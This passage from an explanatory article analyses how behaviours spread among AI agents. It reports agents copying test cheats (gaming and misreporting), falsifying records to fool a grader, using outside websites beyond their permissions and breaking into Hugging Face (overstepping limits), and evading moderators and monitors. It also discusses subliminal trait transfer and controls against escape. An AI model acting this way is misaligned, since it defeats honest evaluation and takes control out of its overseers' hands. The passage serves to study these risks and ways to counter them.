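- **Selection of the successful.** If notes with the shortcut are twice as likely to stay in the file, because their authors passed a test, the share rises to 46%.
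- **The model's own bias.** If the model turns one in ten of the other notes into the shortcut whenever it rewrites them, the share rises to 37%, even if the shortcut has no effect on success.

Imitation and selection can shade into each other. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who each look at a random peer and copy that peer's choice of model and attitude with probability

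p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_j − π_i)))

where π_j is the peer's payoff, π_i is the user's own payoff, and β sets how much success matters. At β = 0, users copy half the peers they look at, however well those peers did, which is pure imitation. At β = 1, they copy a peer who earned 2 points more 88% of the time, and one who earned 2 points less only 12% of the time.

Imitation without selection can produce a lot of structure. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed the edits of OpenAI agents that used a public wiki to help one another with a timed test. The agents tended to copy whatever they could see, in proportion to how common it was. If 20% of the last thirty usernames contained the word "Scout", about 20% of new ones did too.

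De Marzo and colleagues also simulated agents that chose pages at random from the latest hundred edits, with no preference for useful or popular pages. In the simulation, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten usernames, compared with 9.7% on the real wiki. Agents with the same task also had reason to write on the same page, which may explain some of this match.

For the wording of messages, De Marzo and colleagues could separate copying from the model's own habits. If a share ρ of the examples on a page use form A, the chance that the next agent uses A is

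P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

where μ_A is the chance of writing A when every example uses form B, and μ_B is the reverse. An agent that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time.

If each group of agents sees only what the previous group wrote, these habits bring the share of A to μ_A / (μ_A + μ_B), wherever it started. With μ_A = 0.15 and μ_B = 0.05, that share is 75%. If A started at 10%, it would reach about 68% after ten groups, which looks like strong selection although A has no advantage. The two habits were much weaker for terms the agents had invented on the wiki, so whichever term came first had a better chance of lasting.

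Names and capital letters hardly affect whether an agent succeeds, so selection had little effect on how they spread. The wiki data therefore can't show whether cheating spreads by imitation alone. Similar biases affect opinions. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) found that models in conversation quickly moved towards a shared view, partly because each model had a default stance on the topic and tended to agree with any statement put to it.

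### How an accepted cheat spread

The most direct evidence on cheating comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments, each with its design and analysis fixed in writing beforehand. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to report a task they could not complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

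In most of the experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. The table gives results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
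| --- | --- |
| No team and no record | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 33% |
| A live teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A planted cheat, labelled accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

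Much of the early cheating came from the sentence about acceptance, which led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they worked alone with no example to copy. A teammate's example made cheating much more common. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when the record held none, and 96% did when it held one. The same change took GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra's rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

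Rejecting cheats gave weak protection against further cheating. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw its decisions cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives an agent both permission and a method. A rejection removes the permission, but the agent can still read the method and run the visible tests to confirm that it works.

A teammate's warning helped more if it came before the cheat was accepted. After an honest teammate warned them in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when it labelled the cheat as accepted.

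Vaid also reports that cheating carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. These agents were still in the same conversation and could see the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%, so the notes alone passed on the cheating weakly, if at all.

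### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

On one problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. This rise is better evidence of spread than the first 11%, most of which can't have come from copying because only six agents in each network, about 3% of those free to choose, could have seen the planted cheat by then. Vaid found a likely cause of the early cheating in a separate experiment, in which 14% of agents cheated after seeing six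 honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record.

On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions in the networks was a cheat. If the 2% figure includes these submissions, part of the gap between 44% and 2% comes from differences between the problems rather than from the influence of neighbours. The experiment shows that one cheat can spread through a large network, but two problems give little evidence of how often this would happen.

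### When only passing code is handed on

Agents often share only work that has passed a check, so the work other agents imitate has already been selected for passing. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models that learned to defeat a code checker, for example by adding a settings file that reported failed tests as passes. They then gave other agents several of these models' passing submissions as examples for new tasks.

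Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare cheat will grow. Suppose each agent sees k passing submissions, of which a small fraction x are cheats. The chance of seeing one cheat is about kx. An agent that sees one copies it with probability θ, while agents that see none solve the task honestly with probability u. The next fraction of cheats among passing submissions is then about kxθ/u, so the fraction is multiplied each time by

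R = kθ / u

Cheating grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, R is 0.63 if agents can solve 80% of the tasks honestly, but 2 if they can solve only 25%. Cheating spreads on the harder tasks because fewer honest solutions pass the check and reach the next agent.

The experiments broadly fit this. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions tended to reduce the share of cheats as code passed from agent to agent. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and in some it grew.

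The cheat, code that ended the test run early, also changed as Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed it on. They added more comments justifying it, and the comments became more persuasive. When GPT-5.5 retried a test it had failed, it adopted the original cheat in about 4% of cases and the version from the sixth agent in the chain in about 28%. The comments may have changed because agents more readily copied code with persuasive ones. Gemini may also tend to add explanations when it rewrites code. Hu and colleagues did not run a chain without selection, which could have separated these two possible causes.

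Susceptibility varied greatly between models. With ten examples of the settings-file cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the OpenAI models copied and the Claude model refused. The two studies used different cheats and model versions, so neither supports a general ranking of companies.

### How cooperation spreads

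Good behaviour can spread by the same routes. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) gave an early demonstration, which Hammond and colleagues used as a case study. Twelve agents played a donor game for twelve rounds. In each pair, the donor chose how much of its resources to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. Everyone therefore gained if everyone gave, but each agent could do better by keeping its resources. No two agents met twice, so an agent gained from giving only if others later rewarded it for its reputation. Donors could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor.

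The six richest agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own modified versions of the strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose on average among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and fell among GPT-4o agents, which ended up cooperating the least. Hammond and colleagues' summary instead ranks Gemini last. When agents could also pay to punish others, Claude agents rarely did so and became richer, while Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became poorer.

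The outcome also depended on how a population began. Claude agents developed cooperation in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50–54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but an early difference might well decide which norm a population adopts.

The difference between models may come from a bias in how each model rewrites advice, rather than from selection. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes say that they did not rule out such a bias. A neutral control like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used could show whether it exists.

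Nobody seems to have repeated the donor game with newer models. The closest later work, Zúñiga Bolívar's *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Four newer models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then competed as fixed programs. No model rewrote them between generations, so rewriting bias could not affect the result.

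With equal numbers of each type at the start, the cooperative type won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. When two-thirds of the agents started as aggressive and moves sometimes went wrong by accident, the aggressive type took over in 52–77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. Chance alone would give 67%, so selection did little to help the cooperative type under these conditions. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model, although the OpenAI model in the donor game had come last.

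Agents can also agree on a norm openly. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents propose norms in ordinary language and vote on them, and the winning norm guides later rounds. Whether the group adopts a helpful norm still depends partly on the model's biases.

### Misalignment contagion

Agents may also pick up a general disposition from other agents they interact with. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had three agents play social dilemmas for five rounds, talking before each decision. Before and after each game, one agent with ordinary instructions answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others). In some games, one of its opponents was told to win by any means, including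 lying, and the other to value cooperation.

After games in the mixed group, the Machiavellianism score of the Llama 3.3 agent with ordinary instructions rose by 36 percentage points, compared with 6 points after games in which all three agents had ordinary instructions. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose by 25 and 14 points respectively, so a large part of its increase came from playing the game itself. Qwen 2.5 became less Machiavellian in both settings, and gpt-oss-120b hardly changed.

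Repeating the system prompt before every reply usually made matters worse, perhaps because the prompt began by calling the agent "a competitive game player". Chang and colleagues had more success with reminders of traits on which the model had scored at least 85% before the game, such as a statement that it is important to treat people with kindness and respect. Llama's Machiavellianism rose 45 points with the repeated prompt alone, but only 4 points when these reminders were added.

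However, the reminders came from the same collection of statements as the questionnaire. A model that has just read that it adheres to one of these statements will probably agree with similar ones, whether or not its behaviour improves. Chang and colleagues also did not test whether an affected agent went on to affect others. The results are good evidence that other agents can change how some models describe themselves, but weaker evidence that behaviour spreads from one agent to the next.

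### Drift through stored memory

An agent's memory files can carry habits from one task to the next, and to other agents that share the files. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and stored a summary of the strategies it had used. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. The underlying model did not change, but when the agent could see the stored strategies, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

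Refusing a request never helps to repair software, so a memory of successful repairs is unlikely to contain examples of refusal. Selecting strategies for success may therefore have weakened the agent's caution as a side effect. But any long text about coding might have weakened it too. A fair comparison would use an agent with an equally long memory of randomly chosen or failed strategies.

The same work describes memories that more directly favour a harmful shortcut. A customer-service agent whose records linked refunds with good ratings began offering refunds nobody had requested. Across 40 invented cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what their memories showed had succeeded, against the interests of users or the business, more than 60% of the time. The researchers wrote these memories themselves, so the figure measures how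 readily agents follow a bad record, not how often such records arise.

### Telling selection from copying

The remedy for a bad norm depends on why it spreads. If a faulty check selects for it, a better check should help. If agents are imitating whatever they see, someone also has to remove the examples of it.

An experiment could separate these causes by breaking the link between whether an attempt succeeds and whether later agents see it. Suppose a fifth of the first agents cheat, and 80% of cheating attempts pass the check but only 30% of honest ones do. If a shared file receives only passing work, cheating attempts make up 40% of it. If it receives the same number of attempts chosen at random, they make up 20%. Later agents should cheat more often when the file contains only passing work, and the difference between the two groups measures the effect of selection. A third group with an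 empty file would show how often the model cheats without any example.

Researchers could also change the reward partway through. A norm maintained by selection should decline once it is no longer rewarded, but one that agents only imitate could persist for a long time. Vaid's audit line comes close to this test, although it changed what agents believed about the cheat rather than which examples reached them. The line cut copying from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat without approval.

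Records of real incidents are harder to interpret, because agents are not randomly assigned to see a bad example. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation cautions that agents which found a message board full of exploits were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Investigators would need to compare how those agents behaved before and after they read the board.

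## Why an agent culture can become hard for its creators to understand

Vaid could trace how cheating spread because the experiments recorded what every agent saw. Outside an experiment, developers may lack such a record or be unable to make sense of it. An agent culture consists of the practices, beliefs, conventions and records that agents pass to one another and that outlast any single agent. Its creators may fail to understand it because:

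- they do not know where the agents communicate
- there are too many messages to read
- words and conventions have acquired meanings that outsiders don't know
- traits pass through data in which no reader could see them.

### Message boards that nobody planned

Most of the evidence from real agents comes from two incidents at OpenAI in 2026. In one, agents with a web-research task were supposed to read the internet but not write on it (Import AI, 2026). They began posting on public wikis anyway, mainly DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language site for programmers, where they left one another answers to a timed test. De Marzo and colleagues later used these edits to study copying.

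In the other incident, agents communicated inside OpenAI's research system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note to May 12, when an agent in a training run asked others for a missing file. In July, agents taking cybersecurity tests used a new board in the same system to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

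| | Public wikis | OpenAI's research system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First known trace | May 11 | May 12 |
| First person to notice | A wiki moderator, June 2 | An OpenAI team, late May |
| Busiest period studied | June 16–22, about 13,000 edits | July 8–13, over 70,000 messages and files |
| Public disclosure | September 4, by outside researchers | July 21, by OpenAI |

The wiki dates before September come from Willison (2026), *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The boards were in different places and served agents with different tasks. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that an OpenAI spokesperson also said the wiki activity was unrelated to the break-in.

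The two incidents may still have a common cause. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the break-in. It believes the habit began when agents generalised from other training, in which they were allowed to work together.

Agents also reinvented the board inside OpenAI's system after the company erased the original. OpenAI had erased it while rebuilding the affected service in early July, without recognising its importance. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents were using a new board by the afternoon of July 8. That night another agent, unaware of this board, created a third, which became the main one.

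The moderator of DseWiki began deleting the agents' pages as spam nine days after the agents arrived, while the researchers who identified them as AI agents found them after about three months. It is unclear when OpenAI knew. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that officials had learned of the activity weeks before September 4, but Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) says that the company seems to have known many months earlier. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the day after the disclosure that its agents had used wikis as message boards.

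About two weeks after the first note, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the internal board. On June 27 an alert led on-call staff to the board, but they decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not realize that the board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after another alert on July 19, 68 days after the first note. Much of this delay occurred because people did not pass information to one another.

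There may be other boards that nobody has found. Within days of the wiki disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported activity by OpenAI agents on 12 more websites. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reported that volunteers kept finding new sites. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described two incidents that OpenAI classed as critical but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened.

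### More messages than people can read

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the main board, which roughly 1,200 agents had used. OpenAI gave them records of the actions and reasoning of about 1,300 agents, and many of these records were millions of tokens long. Even if the records averaged only one million tokens each, a person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to finish them.

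The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, including some errors that took the investigators a while to catch. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. Using AI agents makes it possible to analyze large records, but people still have to judge how far to trust the analysis.

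Sampling can help answer questions about common behaviour. A random sample of 300 messages has a 95% chance of including at least one example of anything that appears in 1% of messages. But if a single message among 63,000 started a new practice, a sample of that size has less than a 0.5% chance of including it. Someone who relied on sampling would learn what agents usually talked about but could easily miss how a new practice began.

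Public networks for agents have the same problem of scale. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. In nine days, 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, which is more than 50,000 items a day. Within three to five days, they had developed forms of government, economies, tribal identities and organised religion. Pro-human sentiment outnumbered anti-human sentiment by 21 to 1.

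All of this was public, and the researchers could sort it by topic and tone. Language models learn from human writing, where religion and government are common subjects, so their rapid appearance may come more from that writing than from a new culture. The paper's subtitle refers to an "illusion of sociality", which suggests similar caution.

The Hugging Face break-in could have been detected despite the volume of messages. OpenAI already used language models to monitor agents' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. When it later applied this monitoring to the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

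### Words and conventions with local meanings

Agents on the main board called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen the answer to their task by an illegitimate route. They believed that this would disqualify them even if they later found a legitimate route to the answer. An AI security specialist might misread the word, because "poisoning" normally means corrupting a model's training data. The agents also used words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" to manage shared work. Wijk and colleagues found many messages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

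The history of one convention shows how such practices can arise. On July 9 an agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but no other agent ever posted there. About five hours later, a different agent found the board's main listing too crowded, so it created its own inbox and asked others to reply there. A few minutes later, it tried to reply in another agent's inbox and found that the agent didn't have one.

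Another inbox appeared about eight hours after that one, and within minutes another agent inspected it and copied the pattern. By the end of July 13, agents had sent 19,504 messages that used mailboxes.

Two agents seem to have had this idea independently, so a shared convention doesn't prove that one agent copied another. The investigators could tell independent invention from copying because they had the agents' reasoning. With only the messages, they might have traced all the mailboxes back to the failed one.

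In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran experiments on such conventions with populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each encounter, two agents separately picked a name from a fixed list, gaining points if they picked the same one and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. Even so, whole populations settled on a single name.

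Some names won more often than others, even when agents with no history had shown no preference between them. The bias came from how agents responded to successes and failures in earlier encounters, so a developer who tested agents one at a time could have missed it.

The researchers then added a committed minority of agents that always used a different name. A large enough minority could overturn the established convention, and the size needed varied greatly between models.

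A simple calculation shows why there can be a tipping point. Suppose that in a large population, each ordinary agent uses whichever of two names it met more often in its last five encounters. If p is the share of all choices that favour the new name, the chance that an ordinary agent uses it next is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

When a committed minority makes up 16% of the population, fewer than one in ten ordinary agents ever use the new name, but at 17% they all eventually switch. An observer who had worked out what a population's terms meant could therefore find that a small group had changed them.

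Ashery and colleagues chose the list of names themselves, so they could always tell what the agents had agreed on. The agents' conventions were arbitrary but not secret, and agents elsewhere have also mostly used language that people can understand. The OpenAI agents mostly wrote abbreviated English. When a moderator was deleting wiki pages in alphabetical order, one agent warned the others in an ordinary sentence and named a backup page. Anyone could understand the prompts that evolved in the arithmetic market, such as "Silence is mandatory".

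Readable text can still have an effect that nobody can explain, as with Promptbreeder's one-word prompt "SOLUTION". But the evidence so far suggests that agents develop something like workplace jargon, which an outsider can learn from enough examples. Little of it suggests that they soon invent a private language.

### Traits that pass through meaningless data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that one language model can pass a trait to another through training data in which readers cannot detect it. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same base model but was not told that it loved owls.

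When asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no similar change, so training on numbers alone did not cause the effect.

A harmful trait passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with below 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

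Their explanation relies on the two models having the same starting weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from that starting point by a small change, Δ_T. Let J describe how much each of the model's outputs changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output on any input, its own weights change by an amount proportional to

Δ_S = JᵀJ Δ_T

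The overlap between the two changes is then

Δ_S · Δ_T = |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. A student that imitates the teacher's numbers can therefore also move towards the teacher's animal preferences. The proof covers only one small step and doesn't show how strongly any particular trait will transfer.

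If the student has a different base model from the teacher, training on the same output changes its weights in a different way. In the experiments, transmission generally failed unless the teacher and student shared a base model or had closely matched ones. The student also had to train on the numbers, because showing them in a prompt did not pass on the trait.

Agents that read one another's posts can't acquire traits by this route while their weights stay fixed. A new version of a model could, if a developer trained it on text written by agents running on the old version. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on a single model, so their posts would be risky training data for its successors even if a filter removed every mention of cheating.

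Developers can still test how the new model behaves, but they have to think of the right test. For example, asking the model about its favourite animals would reveal a preference for owls but probably nothing about its attitudes to security.

Willison suggests that the agents in the wiki incident may have been in training at the time, and that training could have built knowledge of a useful site into the model's weights. Later agents would then have been able to find the site without reading a message from an earlier one. This is conjecture, and Willison would like OpenAI to say whether it happened.

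### A mistaken belief behind the break-in

The Hugging Face break-in began with a false belief about how OpenAI would score a test. In each task, an agent had to obtain a secret code by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. Many of the tasks were impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

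Within hours the agents had found a shortcut that produced the codes. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the code, so they could have submitted what they had and received full marks. But they believed a grader would also read their records and reject any code obtained by the wrong method, and they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find clues about how this imagined grader worked.

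The agent that had founded the board passed this belief on to a newcomer, which had the same task and a much larger budget and introduced itself about ten hours after the board began. The founder sent it a file of findings and explained that the grader was strict about method. The newcomer accepted this and began assigning work to hundreds of other agents. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with the newcomer.

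Chassang interprets these events as memetic evolution. The agents' goals and beliefs changed as they read the board, and successful agents persuaded others to adopt their ideas, though no agent made a full copy of itself. On this view, the memes that spread included the belief about the grader and the practice of working for the group.

Some of the evidence fits this well. The newcomer noted in its reasoning that its predecessor had already inspected some of the code, so it did not need to check again. Visible success also attracted agents. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of active agents to over 90% after one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. In another case, an agent hesitated because the action seemed unauthorised, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

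The belief about the grader is weaker evidence of inheritance than it first appears, because many agents could have reached the same wrong conclusion by themselves. The task instructions also said that an agent would fail if it used another method, and some agents had read a public paper that described such a check. To measure what the founder's file contributed, researchers would need to give the same task to similar agents without the file and see how many formed the belief.

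The belief also lasted even though it didn't help any agent score better. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't report its score. Without those scores, agents couldn't use results to weed out bad ideas. In these conditions, a meme can persist because it sounds plausible and appears in a file that new agents trust.

Memes also don't explain why so many agents were willing to take part. The agents ran on similar models, faced similar obstacles and had training that may have encouraged both cooperation and cheating. OpenAI reports that attempts to find hidden files or probe the system's limits became more common during training and earned rewards. The agents inherited that tendency through their weights. They picked up particular beliefs, plans and conventions from the board, and Chassang's account applies best to those.

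Techdirt objects to calling such agents "rogue" because it considers the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The objection is reasonable, since many of the causes were human decisions. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards and set impossible tasks. In later tests, adding the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public product cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

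An evolutionary description is useful because it doesn't require any agent to have rebelled. But it can obscure responsibility if it makes the events sound as if nobody decided on them. It also shouldn't leave out what the agents wrote. Many noted that the attack was outside their task and continued, while others called it unethical and refused. We can describe what the agents did, what they recognised and what OpenAI had set up without using "rogue" or "meme", though "meme" helps explain how the plans spread.

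### Whether selection favours opacity

Most of the opacity in these incidents looks like a by-product, which could arise without any agent trying to confuse people. The agents abbreviated because they had to fit messages into short labels, and they created mailboxes because the main listing was crowded. The number of messages also grew with the number of agents.

Some agents tried to hide what they were doing. On the wiki they discussed ways to evade detection, and some edited under a name almost identical to an administrator's, though the researchers could not explain why. On the Hugging Face board, at least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated grader, not a person. But about 7% of the records contained small falsified test entries, which make a record less reliable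 for human readers too. Pressure to pass an evaluation can therefore make agents' behaviour harder for people to understand as a side effect.

Messages usually spread to new agents more readily when they are easy to understand. More than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours because each could read what the others had written. People could read it too. A private code would have kept out new agents as well as investigators.

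Monitoring could give coded messages an advantage over plain-English ones. Suppose each plain-English copy of a trick leads to 0.8 new copies a day, while a coded copy leads to only 0.2 because fewer newcomers understand it. Without monitoring, plain copies multiply by 1.8 a day and coded ones by 1.2. If monitors delete half of the plain copies each day but only a tenth of the coded ones, plain copies multiply by 0.9 and coded ones by 1.08, so the coded version spreads while the plain one dies out. If monitors still delete a tenth of the coded copies, coded copies grow faster than plain ones once monitors delete more than 40% of the plain copies each day.

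The wiki provides a small example of deletion shaping what survives. The moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, so agents gave their backup pages names beginning with "ZZZ". They had noticed the pattern and responded deliberately, which is closer to learning than to blind selection. The new names did not hide the pages from anyone who looked for them.

Neither incident shows agents' language becoming steadily harder to read as monitoring increased. An experiment could test for this by letting similar groups of agents share notes while monitors delete the notes they can read, at different rates in different groups. A control group would lose the same number of notes at random. If selection favours opacity, the notes should become harder for outsiders to understand in the monitored groups but not in the control group.

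## Ways to change what is selected

Monitors that delete only the messages they can read may favour messages they can't read. Other controls can backfire in the same way, because every control changes which variants survive. Anyone proposing a control has to consider what it will favour as well as what it will stop.

Both sides of the dispute about domestication want to change what gets copied. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that whether evolving AI becomes dangerous depends on what selection favours and on who decides which systems reproduce. On the other side, according to the abstract that The Living Library reprinted, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would restrict copying, treat variants of a model as if they were genes, and change selection so that deception is no longer an advantage. Other authors would intervene in competition itself.

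### Control over copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to control all AI reproduction centrally. If no system could start a copy without human approval, the ecosystem scenario could not begin. The earlier *Robot Evolution* describes a possible version for physical machines, in which a reproduction centre would build every new robot. Its operators could count the robots, limit daily production, test each robot before release, and shut the centre down to halt evolution.

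Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, but a copy does nothing until someone runs it. Computing power, which people allocate in Harris's model, is therefore easier to control than copying. People would lose this control if agents could obtain computing power without permission. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which models copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer.

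*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal version of the same idea. Every copy of an agent would be registered and have no broader permissions than the agent that made it. A master policy would also set combined limits for all the copies. Without such limits, a thousand copies each allowed to spend $100 could spend $100,000 in total. The proposal still needs testing, and the paper recommends simulations to compare combinations of controls.

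The main danger is partial control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says control must be "absolute and complete", because anything less will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape. Chassang compares this to antibiotic doses that are too weak to stop ordinary bacteria but can still favour resistant ones.

Whether a weak control has this effect depends on how much the ability to evade it reduces an agent's rate of copying. Suppose agents that can evade a control leave 5% fewer copies than ordinary agents when nobody enforces it. A control that removes 2% of ordinary agents each round is then too weak to favour evasion. One that removes 10% does favour it, and evaders that start as 1% of the population become a majority after about 85 rounds.

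Complete control would rule out escape, but imperfect control can still make it much less likely. If one altered copy in a million is able to escape, limiting the number of altered copies to 10,000 leaves about a 1% chance that any of them can, compared with 63% for a million copies.

### The evolvability risk assessment

Complete control over copying would also cover a lot of harmless software. Rana and Singh therefore want regulators to first find out which systems can evolve. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing risk management, with the central question "Can this system become a lineage?"

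Assessors would look for five properties. Two cases from earlier sections show how the assessment might work:

| Property | Arithmetic market | Hugging Face break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies itself or starts new agents | Software copied agents under a fixed rule | No sign that agents copied themselves |
| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | Prompts | Notes and files on a message board |
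| Produces variants | A model rewrote the prompts | Agents posted new plans and methods |
| Faces selection, such as by profit, test scores or survival | Profit and bankruptcy | Agents took up plans that seemed to work |
| Can reach outside systems, such as browsers or cloud servers | No | Yes |

An assessor who only counted properties would misjudge the relative risk of the market and the break-in. The market had a complete evolutionary loop and harmed nobody. The agents in the break-in had only part of such a loop, but they had access to outside systems.

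Rana and Singh's release thresholds partly account for this, since several of them limit access. No agent could acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Agents would have to run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and an independent log would record their high-risk actions. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would also have to show, in tests specified beforehand, that people could still shut the agent down in unfamiliar conditions.

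Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of those they propose are yes-or-no rules, and their short commentary contains no data on how well the rules would work. An operator could copy the most profitable prompts by hand every week without breaking any of them, and the arithmetic market suggests that this could still ruin accuracy.

An assessment of this kind is increasingly needed because one system can now contain much of the loop. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. It can also combine these revisions with updates to the underlying model.

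### Limits on what agents inherit

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records. These would cover system prompts, memories, tools, reward models, deployment settings, adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour) and merges of several models. If an agent misbehaved, its developer could look up which other agents had inherited something from it.

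Chassang proposes having standard procedures ready for that moment. Staff would contain the agent, trace every file it had created or opened, and block other agents from accessing those files.

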